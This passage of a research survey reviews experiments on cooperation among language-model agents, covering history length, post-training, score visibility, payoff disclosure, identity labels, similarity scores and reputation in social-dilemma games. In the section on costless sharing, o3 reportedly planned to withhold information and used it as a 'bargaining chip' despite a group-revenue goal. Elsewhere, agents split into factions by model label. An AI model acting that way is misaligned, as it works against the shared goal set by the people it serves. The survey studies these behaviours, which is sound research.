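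Liu and colleagues argue that even one agent that sees a long history can spread distrust through a group. This fits the results for GPT-OSS-20B, whose groups contributed 47% of the time when everyone saw 2 rounds and 28% when one agent saw 80. But Llama-4-Scout's contributions rose from 83% to 89% after the same change.

### What written reasoning adds

The abstract attributes the collapse to "eroding forward-looking intent rather than rising paranoia", but one of the paper's figures shows a "paranoia ratio" that rises with history length. The two are compatible because the ratio compares defensive words, such as "risk" and "betray", with cooperative words, such as "trust" and "mutual". Between 2 and 80 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's ratio rose because its cooperative words fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand, while its defensive words fell only from 14.4 to 12.9. Of the five models analyzed,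 only Llama-4-Scout increased its use of defensive words, by 7%.

Word counts are weak evidence about causes, though, because an agent that has decided to cooperate will naturally write about cooperation when it explains its choice.

Showing agents more history reduced cooperation less when they did not reason in writing. Averaged over all 28 combinations, cooperation fell from 77% to 50% between 2 and 80 visible rounds when agents wrote out their reasoning, and from 75% to 60% when they gave only an action. The paper's examples show larger differences because they use the game where reasoning mattered most for each model. With 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in the trust game 7% of the time with reasoning and always without it. Gemma did the opposite in the public goods game, contributing 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

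Without reasoning, Gemma hardly reacted to the record at all. At almost every length, it always cooperated in the traveller's dilemma and never contributed to the public good. An agent that ignores the record can't be harmed by a longer one, so removing reasoning may reduce the memory curse partly by removing reciprocity. (The exception was a history of three rounds, where Gemma contributed 79% of the time. Several other models' results also jump at exactly this length, which may be an error in the data.)

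Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its contributions rose from 50% to almost 100%. Cooperation also rose in three games outside the training data: from 35% to 100% in the trust game, from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma, and from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma.

The researchers selected the training examples by reasoning style, not by action, but 98% of the reasoning in that style ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate whatever the record contains. Its cooperation in the trust game rose from 38% to 92% even with two visible rounds, so the training did much more than counteract the effect of a long history. Testing the fine-tuned model against a partner that keeps defecting would show whether it still cooperates conditionally or now cooperates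 unconditionally.

### The role of post-training

A follow-up, *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), suggests that much of the sensitivity to long records comes from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. The study compared three versions of each of seven small open-weight models. The base version had only learned to continue text, the second had also trained on example answers, and the third had trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200-round games in which they saw either the last 2 or the last 40 rounds.

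Averaged over six games, the longer record reduced cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in the base models, 8.1 in the versions trained on examples and 10.9 in the versions with further training. The extra drop after training on examples was 6.9 points, but this estimate is uncertain because there were only seven models, and its 95% interval runs from almost 0 to about 14. InternLM2 showed the opposite pattern, with cooperation falling by 7.6 points in its base version and by less than 3 in its later versions.

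Base models aren't necessarily more forgiving. With 40 visible rounds, three of the seven base models contributed at least 98% of the time in the public goods game, whatever the return. They apparently ignored the incentives and may have ignored their partners too. Post-training may therefore make agents more responsive to what others did, which reciprocity requires but which harms cooperation when the record contains defections.

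*Coopshift* also tested removing the records altogether. The post-trained models made single public goods decisions, either with or without records from earlier games in the prompt. When another round was likely, showing the records reduced contributions from 58% to 42% in the models trained on examples and from 63% to 41% in those with further training.

Showing the record also reduced average contributions, by 16 and 12 points, when the prompt announced that this was the last round, although the effect varied widely between models. An optimiser would contribute nothing in a last round whether or not it saw the record, so this response fits reciprocity or copying better. However, hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which might have had its own effect.

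This seems to contradict *The Memory Curse*, where agents without a history mostly kept their points. The results probably differ because the models act differently by default when they see no history. Hiding a bad record helps cooperation if a model contributes by default, but it removes the model's only reason to cooperate if it defects by default.

### Why findings on memory conflict

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, found a collapse with far shorter histories. They placed 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in a two-dimensional space, where agents could move and play a prisoner's dilemma with anyone nearby. Each agent had a randomly assigned personality and could see up to three past interactions with each neighbour.

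| Past interactions visible | Cooperation with assigned personalities | Cooperation without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

This result is compatible with the finding that one or two rounds of history help, because agents with no memory in this experiment still saw whether each neighbour was currently cooperating or defecting. That is roughly the information a one-round history provides, so the experiment did not compare agents that had no information with agents that had some.

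The records also contained many defections from the beginning. Half the agents started as defectors, and the program reversed 3% of all choices at random. Assigned personalities added more defections, because disagreeable or anxious agents defected more readily. Agents could also move away from one another, and both players lost points when they both defected, so leaving was often better than staying. With three visible interactions and assigned personalities, the average agent had 2.5 neighbours instead of 17.6.

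Hishiki and colleagues note that earlier computer models of memory also gave conflicting results. Longer memory helped cooperation in some models and harmed it in others, while in a third group an intermediate length worked best. The researchers who built those models decided in advance how agents would use their memory. The theory of longer memory suggests that remembering more can help an agent that uses the extra information to respond gently, but not one that treats every old defection as a reason to defect again.

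Deleting part of a partner's bad record does not always restore cooperation either. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues had four commercial models play 20 rounds against a partner that always defected. At round 14, they either deleted the partner's defections or cut the history to the last three or seven rounds. Cooperation fell by 4 to 7 percentage points after these changes, compared with 5 points when the history was left intact.

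Monoli and colleagues conclude that the agents had settled into a pattern of retaliation that persisted without the evidence. But a language model has no memory of the game outside its prompt, and this experiment gave it little reason to cooperate. The partner always defected, so shortening the history left only defections, and deleting the defections left no record of the partner. Defecting also remained the best reply. A partner that could switch to cooperating would have made this a much better test of forgiveness.

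People also seem to cooperate most when they see a limited amount of history. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in anonymous groups of eight and saw between zero and four past encounters. Cooperation peaked at an intermediate number. Most of the agents in *The Memory Curse* also cooperated most with a short history. However, the human experiment tested nothing close to 40 or 80 rounds, and people may skim or forget a long list that a model receives in full every time.

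### Accidents early in the record

A single accidental defection matters less in a longer record if the agent responds to the share of cooperative rounds, since one defection is half of a two-round history but only about 1% of an 80-round one. A longer record doesn't reduce the accident's effect on an agent that responds to any visible defection.

Suppose two agents always cooperate when no visible round contains a defection, and otherwise each cooperates with probability one half. After an accidental defection, they return to steady cooperation only when enough consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation have pushed every defection out of view.

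| History length | Average number of rounds until they recover |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 84 |
| 5 | 1,364 |

If agents saw the last five rounds, most pairs would fail to recover within a 500-round game. The original accident would drop out of view after five rounds, but the agents' reactions to it would keep adding defections to the record.

Gemma's written reasoning in the trust game shows a similar difference. With two visible rounds, one agent decided to cooperate after a defection because this might break the pattern. With 80 visible rounds, an agent in round 256 observed that its partner consistently defected and chose to keep defecting too.

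Accidental defections are especially harmful at the start. In round 2, a defection from round 1 is the entire record, however many rounds agents can see, so even an agent that responds to the share of defections in the record will react strongly. If agents see two rounds, that defection is gone by round 4. If they see 80, it stays in the prompt through round 81, along with all the retaliation that followed. After a cooperative start, a long record can make agents that respond to shares more willing to overlook a later accident. Researchers could measure this directly by placing one defection early or late in an otherwise cooperative record and varying how long it stays visible.

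## Experiments that vary whether agents see scores, payoffs and identities

Besides past actions, a prompt may show everyone's earnings, what a partner could gain, or which model a partner runs on. This information can support reciprocity by showing who has helped. It can also lead to social comparison by showing who is ahead, or help agents coordinate by showing what others are doing now.

Coordination, social comparison and reciprocity each need their own test. Researchers can isolate coordination by giving all agents one shared goal, so that no agent has a reason to repay or outdo another. They can isolate social comparison by adding a scoreboard that shows only scores agents could already work out from the actions they see. In a test of reciprocity, helping must reduce the helper's own payoff, and the agent must see what its partner did without being able to gain from responding.

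### Hiding scores when helping is free

Yadav and colleagues' costless-sharing experiment bears most directly on social comparison. Ten agents running on the same model work for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four of the 100 pieces of information spread across the group. The agents are told to maximise the group's revenue, but each earns revenue only from the tasks it submits. A simple program that requests everything it needs and answers every request completes 204 tasks.

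Agents normally see a board listing everyone's revenue. In the limited-visibility condition, the researchers removed this board, the public system messages and each agent's memory of its own private thoughts. The table gives the average number of completed tasks in five runs, with 95% margins. All eight models date from 2025.

| Model | Normal visibility | Limited visibility | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
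| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 ± 1.6 | 25.2 ± 5.2 | +113.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 ± 8.6 | 117.1 ± 8.3 | +48.8% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 ± 17.3 | 133.0 ± 6.5 | +29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 ± 8.7 | 118.0 ± 7.1 | +26.2% |
| o3 | 34.4 ± 2.6 | 42.0 ± 12.6 | +22.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 ± 7.3 | 64.4 ± 12.3 | +3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 ± 2.9 | 161.8 ± 3.4 | +0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 ± 9.6 | 112.2 ± 21.9 | −15.0% |

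The changes for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 could easily be due to chance, since their intervals overlap. GPT-5-mini's gain is also less certain than it looks, because the paper's appendix puts the same normal-visibility result at 75.2 ± 33.7.

Competition caused by the revenue board can explain only some of the results. If the board made agents competitive, hiding it should have made them more willing to answer requests. GPT-5-mini's response rate did rise, from 45% to 58%, but o3's fell from 60% to 51% and DeepSeek-R1's from 52% to 45%, even though both completed more tasks. GPT-4.1-mini's response rate hardly changed. It improved because it submitted 28% of the tasks it was able to finish, up from 11%, which reflects competence more than rivalry.

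Removing the private thoughts makes the result even harder to interpret. In the runs Yadav and colleagues analysed, 39% of o3's thoughts contained explicit plans to withhold information, bargain or put itself first. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". An agent that can no longer read its earlier plans may stop bargaining whether or not it sees the scores, so the gains can't be attributed to hiding the scores alone. Removing only the revenue board would be a much better test of that effect.

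The board may also help agents coordinate. Yadav and colleagues suggest that stronger cooperators, such as Claude Sonnet 4, rely on public signs of progress. For example, an agent that sees another falling behind could send it information without waiting for a request.

Scores can also affect whom agents imitate. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulate a group that harvests a shared resource, such as a fishery, and has to work out for itself how its actions affect its earnings. Agents see the results of a few randomly chosen peers. In the version with simple programmed agents, agent i copies the strategy of peer k with probability

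1/(1 + exp(−δ(Pₖ − Pᵢ)))

where P is each agent's payoff and δ measures how strongly agents favour high earners. An agent copies an equally successful peer half the time. If δ times the difference in payoffs is 2, it copies the richer peer 88% of the time.

Someone who overharvests earns more in the short run, so this rule spreads overharvesting unless penalties remove the advantage. Language model agents do not have to follow the rule, because they read about their peers' results and decide how to respond. Gupta and colleagues report that social learning and punishment can produce cooperation in groups running on different models. But their agents also vote on a common norm, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of comparing earnings.

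### Revealing what a deal is worth

An agent can also use information about payoffs to work out how much it could demand from its partner. *Who Should Know What?* tested this with ten models, most of them much newer than those in the sharing task. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own gains.

The experiment used three kinds of market. In the trading game, two agents exchange goods they value differently. In bargaining, a buyer and a seller negotiate one price. In the double auction, three buyers and three sellers submit prices at the same time, and a pair trades only if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price.

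With the least disclosure, agents know only their own values or costs. With coarse disclosure, they also learn some information about others: in trade, the partner's ranking of the goods; in bargaining, whether a mutually beneficial price exists; and in the auction, the order of buyers' values and sellers' costs. Full disclosure reveals the exact numbers. The table shows the percentage of the maximum possible gain that agents achieved in some of the trades and auctions.

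| Market and model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, GPT-6 Sol | 98 | 91 |
| Trade, GPT-5.1 | 97 | 88 |
| Trade, GPT-6 Luna | 69 | 79 |
| Trade, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72 | 86 |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 95 | 64 |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97 | 62 |
| Auction, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 |
| Auction, Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 92 |

In trade, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 did poorly when they saw only rankings and improved when they saw exact values. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already found nearly all the gains with rankings alone, so exact values could do little to improve their choice of goods to exchange. With exact values, GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers that increased its own gain but reduced the total. In markets that gave the second agent more opportunity to make such counteroffers, they rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent gained 11 percentage points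 of the maximum, while the first lost 22.5.

The auction losses came from buyers bidding less than sellers asked. Suppose a buyer values a good at 100 and it costs the seller 60. If the buyer bids 85 and the seller asks 75, they trade and share a gain of 40. Once both know the exact numbers, the buyer might bid 65 and the seller might ask 95, so they don't trade and the whole gain is lost. Under full disclosure, sellers asked for prices further above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine. The six pairings of different models also did worse under full disclosure, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

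When Grok 4.7 could exchange up to six messages in bargaining, full disclosure led to more agreements but made them less fair on average. Its agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, while the average fairness score of its agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17. An equal split scores 1, and a single deal scoring 0.17 would give one side about 96% of the gain.

Exact values helped more when good trades were harder to find. With ten goods instead of two, full disclosure improved the results of nine models and barely changed GPT-6 Sol's. A mediator that received the exact values and proposed deals also achieved nearly the maximum gain.

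These losses are hard to attribute to reciprocity, because the auction consists of one simultaneous decision and shows no past behaviour. The losses can arise even if agents don't care who is ahead, as long as they know how much the other side could concede. Bargaining power is therefore a separate reason why disclosing payoffs can reduce cooperation.

### Seeing what a partner is doing

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of coordination. In a virtual home, two agents, a robot and a simulated human, work together on household tasks such as moving plates to the kitchen. They share one goal and cannot send each other messages. In the basic condition, each agent sees only the objects in its own view.

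The researchers added two kinds of information, which agents could access only while they were in the same room. One was the partner's visible activity, such as "Picking apple_0", and the objects the partner could currently see. The other was a merged record of where the agents had found objects, which did not identify which agent had found each one. The researchers ran 1,000 tasks once in each condition.

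| Information added | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: success / unnecessary work / steps | Llama-3.1-8B: success / unnecessary work / steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% / 44% / 4,118 | 61% / 62% / 4,214 |
| Partner's activity | 81% / 33% / 3,193 | 59% / 59% / 4,022 |
| Merged object record | 80% / 38% / 3,081 | 54% / 70% / 4,914 |
| Both | 81% / 33% / 2,911 | 62% / 59% / 3,781 |

Seeing the partner's activity reduced unnecessary work in all four models tested. For Gemini, the merged record shortened tasks by a quarter without changing the success rate. The same record made Llama less successful and much slower unless Llama could also see what its partner was doing. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that Llama couldn't tell which changes in the house its partner had made. Accurate information can therefore harm coordination even when no agent would gain from misusing it.

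Asking agents to predict their partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information. The agents mentioned their partners much more often in their reasoning, but they may have skipped work because they wrongly expected the partner to do it.

Agents can also see others' contributions when they act in turn. In an ordinary public goods game played this way, the last player sees what the others gave and can't influence it, and contributing still lowers that player's own earnings. If the player gives more after large contributions than after small ones, neither coordination nor hope of a later reward explains the difference. Sequential play could therefore isolate reciprocity, although researchers would still have to rule out copying.

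Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, use sequential play for a different purpose. Their agents solve a shared problem one after another, and each agent's contribution is its written answer. An agent sees either the previous answer only or all earlier answers, and the last answer becomes the group's result. The reward for agent i is

−ℓᵢ + ρC/n − P·1(C < B) + γcᵢC/B

where ℓᵢ is the agent's cost, cᵢ is the score of its own answer, C is the score of the final answer, n is the number of agents and B is the score needed to succeed. The group shares a return ρC, and each agent loses P if the group falls short of B. The last term, weighted by γ, pays an agent more for a good answer of its own, especially when the group also does well.

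Liang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, contributing effort is then the only equilibrium. They also train the agents on this reward, so an agent that contributes after seeing good work may simply be maximising its reward. The experiment therefore does not test reciprocity. Earlier answers give agents material to build on, but the best amount to show for this purpose depended on the task, and showing less sometimes worked better.

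### Naming the other model

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models contribute more when told they are playing against themselves. Two models played a 20-round public goods game in which each received 10 points per round. Each point contributed returned 0.8 points to both players, so contributing a point lowered a player's own earnings by 0.2. The prompt described the other player as either "another AI agent" or the same model. The second description was false in the first two studies, where GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3-235B.

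The prompts also asked models to favour either the collective or themselves, or gave only the rules. The table covers games where both players had the same goal, and shows how many more points per round each model contributed when told it was playing against itself.

| Model | Collective goal, study 1 | Collective goal, study 2 | Selfish goal, study 1 | Selfish goal, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
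| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In study 1, "selfish" models gave more to a supposed copy of themselves and "collective" models gave less. Most of these differences shrank or changed sign in study 2, which reworded the prompts, stopped reminding models of their opponent each round and no longer asked for reasoning. In study 3, where models actually played with three copies of themselves, Claude Sonnet 4 with a collective goal instead gave more when told this, by up to 2.5 points.

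Some of the differences in study 1 appeared in the first round, before the models had seen any contributions, so they can't be a response to the other player's behaviour. But identity may not be the only cause. In study 2, the anonymous prompt describes a game "against" another AI and mentions "your opponent", while the named prompt describes a game "with" a particular model and refers to "everyone". Study 3 used almost the same wording. The less competitive language might have raised contributions even without a name.

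Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, controlled for the meaning of names much more carefully. They formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five families of open-weight models. In one game, the agents elected a leader. Each agent voted and sent a message to two others in every round, and the group succeeded if one candidate received at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. In the other, the agents voted to remove members of the group one at a time. No agent gained anything by favouring its own family or lost anything by being removed.

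The researchers ran each setting 50 times and used the agents' votes and messages to group those that tended to agree. They then scored how closely these groups matched the model families, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). With family labels hidden, the score never exceeded 0.08. With true labels visible, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.53 in the election and from 0.55 to 0.76 in the removal game.

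False labels had a similar effect. In the removal game with 12 agents and equally large families, clusters scored 0.58 against the false labels and 0.03 against the true families. When colours replaced the family names, labels that matched the real families produced a score of 0.67. The agents were following the labels, since neither a similar writing style nor a company's reputation can explain this pattern.

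The next table compares groups that saw true labels with groups that saw none. A value of 1.4 means 40% more, and 0.9 means 10% less.

| Task and group size | Rounds | Words and reasoning generated (tokens) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election, 9 agents | 1.42 | 1.76 | 0.96 |
| Election, 12 agents | 1.46 | 1.82 | 0.86 |
| Election, 25 agents | 1.38 | 1.86 | 0.85 |
| Removal, 9 agents | 1.16 | 1.37 | 0.89 |
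| Removal, 12 agents | 1.09 | 1.35 | 0.61 |
| Science questions, 9 agents | 1.31 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Science questions, 12 agents | 1.15 | 1.09 | 0.89 |

In the last task, agents elected a leader whose answer to a difficult science question became the group's answer. Visible labels made correct answers less likely, so they hurt performance in a task that required a correct answer as well as in games that required only agreement.

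Del Giudice and colleagues call this splitting "factionalism". It resembles favouritism, but failed coordination could produce it too. Agents that have to agree on an arbitrary choice may look for an obvious shared feature to organise around, such as a label, but different agents can settle on different labels. In a group of nine with three families of three, a candidate needs seven votes, so even a united family needs four votes from outside.

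Because no agent has anything at stake, this design isolates the effect of labels on coordination, but it does not show whether agents would give up points to help their own family. Even when the family is hidden, agents know which agent sent each message, so they could still reciprocate towards individuals.

### Telling agents how similar they are

A model's name gives only a vague idea of how it will act. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents a similarity score from 0% to 100% before a single prisoner's dilemma. The agents saw no history and expected no future rounds, so reciprocity could not affect the result.

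Similarity can still give a selfish agent a reason to cooperate if it treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. Take the payoffs from the introduction, and suppose both agents currently plan to defect and earn 1 point each. If one of them switches to cooperating, and the other switches too with probability s, the first expects

2s + 0(1 − s) = 2s

Switching benefits the agent if s is above 1/2, the same threshold as for the continuation probability under grim trigger. This reasoning is controversial. Causal decision theory holds that an agent should defect because its choice does not *cause* the other agent to cooperate.

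When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it gave a similarity score, six of the nine models never cooperated at 0% but always cooperated once the score reached a threshold, which was between 60% and 80% depending on the model. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but fell back to 0% at higher scores. In their written reasoning, the models mostly discussed their own payoffs, which suggests that they used similarity to predict what the other agent would do more than as a reason to be kind to it.

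The score worked less well in a public goods game with more than two players, even though Kundu and colleagues calculate the same threshold of 1/2 for that game. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. Three models cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

The models were also poor at judging whether a similarity score was informative. The researchers told five of them that the score came from comparing coin tosses or die rolls, which don't predict how an agent will play. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised this, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. An agent that wants to exploit others could therefore benefit from a fabricated score.

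Letting models judge similarity themselves didn't solve the problem. When the similarity score was based on how often two models gave the same answers on a difficult exam, they earned an average of 1.02 points, barely more than the payoff for mutual defection. When the models instead read each other's answers and explanations and estimated their own similarity, the average rose to 1.62. They cooperated more because they judged themselves to be much more alike than their answers were.

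### People who think others may use AI

Identity information can also change how people reciprocate. In Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, participants in Bonn played a public goods game once, in groups of four with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. No one in the main comparison could use AI. Half learned that nobody else in their group could either, while the others learned that some group members might use AI to help them decide.

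Participants contributed 9.5 tokens when nobody could use AI and 7.4 when others might, although the difference was only just significant in a one-sided test. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI. They predicted that others would contribute similar amounts in both cases (7.8 and 7.3 tokens), but thought others would consider a lower contribution appropriate when AI might be used (8.6 and 6.6 tokens). Lower expectations of others' behaviour therefore explain little of the drop in contributions.

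Atella-Suri and Kube also had participants fill in a contribution table like the one in the Zurich experiments. The share of conditional cooperators was similar, at 73% without AI and 80% with it. But when the others' average rose by 10 tokens, conditional cooperators who knew that others might use AI raised their own contribution by about 1.4 tokens less than those in the group without AI. Reciprocity was therefore weaker in response to the same contributions, even though the conditions differed only in what participants knew about how others might have made their decisions.

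## Reputation experiments among language model agents

A reputation links an agent's name to its past behaviour, so that strangers can decide whether to help it. Language model agents usually cooperate more when they have such records, but the size of the increase varies widely. In *CoopEval*, which compares several ways of supporting cooperation, mixed groups of agents given records achieved at best about a third of the possible gains. In another experiment, where agents exchanged written gossip, five of the eight models cooperated at least 94% of the time.

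### Ten generations of a donor game

Much of this research builds on Vallinder and Hughes's donor game. They tested three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o) in populations of 12 agents, all running on the same model within a population. Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy before playing. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived to the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Donors saw how much the recipient currently owned, as well as the short chain of earlier donations described in the introduction.

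Over ten generations, average wealth rose in the Claude populations and fell in all five GPT-4o runs, while several Gemini runs improved and then crashed. Cooperation rose sharply in only three of Claude's five runs, where first-generation agents gave away 50% to 54% of their resources on average. It failed in the two runs that started at 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation develops only if a population starts above some threshold, though five runs are too few to establish one.

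The agents' strategies help explain why the models diverged. One tenth-generation Claude agent gives 62% at first. After that, it takes a weighted average of the donations in the chain, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own donation, 19% on the next and 5% on the last, and adds 19 percentage points, up to a maximum of 89%. A population of such agents would reach the maximum by the third round. This agent gives more than it observes, whereas most human conditional cooperators give a little less.

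A tenth-generation GPT-4o agent starts by donating 6% and never donates more than 42%. It raises its donation only if somebody in the chain gave more than 50%. No agent with this strategy can give that much, so a population of them would stay at 6%.

Vallinder and Hughes designed the chain so that donors could recognise a justified refusal, but the Claude agent uses it differently. Suppose Ann gave Bob 30%, Bob had earlier given Carol 20%, and Carol had given someone else 50%. The formula gives Ann 48%. If Bob had given Carol 80%, Ann would get about 60%. A standing rule would instead give Ann more when Bob had been stingy, because she then had a good reason to give him little.

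When Vallinder and Hughes cut the chain to a single donation, cooperation grew less in the Claude populations and Gemini's gains disappeared. A longer chain may allow more complex norms, or it may only let donors see how generous the population is. The Claude strategy fits the second explanation, although it comes from a single randomly chosen agent.

In another version, donors could also spend resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's resources. Claude agents did this in 0.06% of encounters and ended up somewhat richer than they did without the option, while Gemini agents did it in 14% and ended up much poorer.

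*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that outcomes in games like this largely follow from the payoffs, which the experimenter sets. Payoffs matter, but they were the same for all three models and in all five Claude runs, so they can't explain why some populations prospered and others stayed poor.

### Fixed partners and changing partners

Tewolde and colleagues tested newer models under a wider range of conditions. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They prompted each agent to maximise its own points. In the repeated games, agents saw the previous three rounds and were told there was an 80% chance of another round.

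The table compares average earnings in four games. A score of 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects, and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repeated, same partners | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Changing partners, first-order records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
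| Changing partners, higher-order records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In single games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. First-order reputation records raised the average score from 0.07 to 0.32, but agents still did only about half as well as with fixed partners. In the traveller's dilemma, reputation did not help.

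Mediators and contracts worked best, and neither depends on past behaviour. A mediator is a program that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a rule that the players know in advance. For example, it might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. A contract transfers points between players according to their actions. If each defector in the prisoner's dilemma must give the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating becomes the best choice whatever the other player does. The agents proposed these arrangements and voted on them.

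With a mediator or contract, an agent doesn't have to predict how strangers will react to its record, because the consequences come in the same round. However, somebody has to carry out the delegated moves or enforce the payments, and agents with different owners may be unable to arrange this.

Reputation worked poorly even though the incentives were large enough to support cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 point immediately, and the defection stays on record for three rounds. If partners respond by defecting, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points. A selfish agent should therefore cooperate if it expects others to act on the record.

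### A good record earned little in return

With changing partners, agents punished defectors, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

This does not necessarily mean that agents distrust a good record. No agent has a history in the first round, and by later rounds many have met defectors and may be more cautious with everyone. Researchers could test this by introducing a newcomer halfway through the game and comparing how agents treat the newcomer with how they treat a known cooperator.

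Agents that punish defection but don't reliably reward cooperation can make cooperation collapse. Suppose agents cooperate with 60% of partners who cooperated in the previous round and 10% of those who defected. If 80% of agents cooperate in the first round, 50% will in the second and 35% in the third, and the rate will level off at 20%. Throughout, agents are six times as likely to cooperate with a cooperator as with a defector.

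Cooperative agents seem to have earned the least when partners changed. The two versions of Gemini were more cooperative than the other models in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, where 50% to 100% of the other models' choices were uncooperative. Both versions were among the top three models when partners stayed the same, but they had the lowest average scores when partners changed. In the public goods game with higher-order records, they earned slightly less than they would have if everyone had kept everything.

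Changing partners also spread the harm from defection, since a few defectors can affect everyone when partners rotate. With fixed partners, a defector affects only its own games, and two cooperative agents can keep cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that rotation may "poison the well", because agents would then have to judge correctly who was at fault in each past conflict.

The agents' written reasoning is consistent with this. When partners changed, agents mentioned uncertainty about the others' intentions in 58% of decisions. They occasionally gave reciprocity as a reason, but only when partners stayed the same.

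### Why more context did not help

Average scores fell from 0.32 to 0.23 with higher-order records, which should have helped agents distinguish a justified refusal from a selfish one. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the additional information, or the way they presented it, did more harm than good.

The evidence for this comes mostly from the trust game, which accounts for almost two thirds of the difference. Tewolde and colleagues also tried other history lengths and continuation probabilities in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents with higher-order records did better than those with first-order records in two of the five settings and worse in the other three.

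The presentation is a plausible cause. In the example prompt that Tewolde and colleagues print, each past match contains a nested list of the partner's earlier matches, which contain further lists, so the 14 entries describe only six different matches. Donors in Vallinder and Hughes's game saw at most three donations in a row, and the longer chain helped there. Agents may therefore be able to use higher-order information when someone has already selected the relevant part.

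Agents with changing partners also tended to score higher when another round was less likely, although a shorter future gives a selfish agent less reason to protect its reputation. This may be partly due to how Tewolde and colleagues calculate scores. They run 15 rounds and weight each one by the probability that the game would last that long. The first three rounds make up about two thirds of the score at a continuation probability of 0.7, but only about a third at 0.9. If cooperation declines during the game, the score will be higher at 0.7 even if agents behave the same way at both probabilities.

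Shortening the history also seemed to help, but only at two rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with first-order records averaged 1.49 points with two visible rounds, 1.41 with three and 1.42 with four.

Tewolde and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues (2001), in which people tended to give more under indirect than under direct reciprocity. But the people in that experiment had received help and could pay it forward, so the result doesn't show that people respond better to a stranger's record. The donor experiment by Bolton and colleagues is a closer comparison. People there cooperated more when they also saw how the recipient's previous partner had behaved, whereas the agents in *CoopEval* did not benefit from similar context.

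### Letting agents write the record

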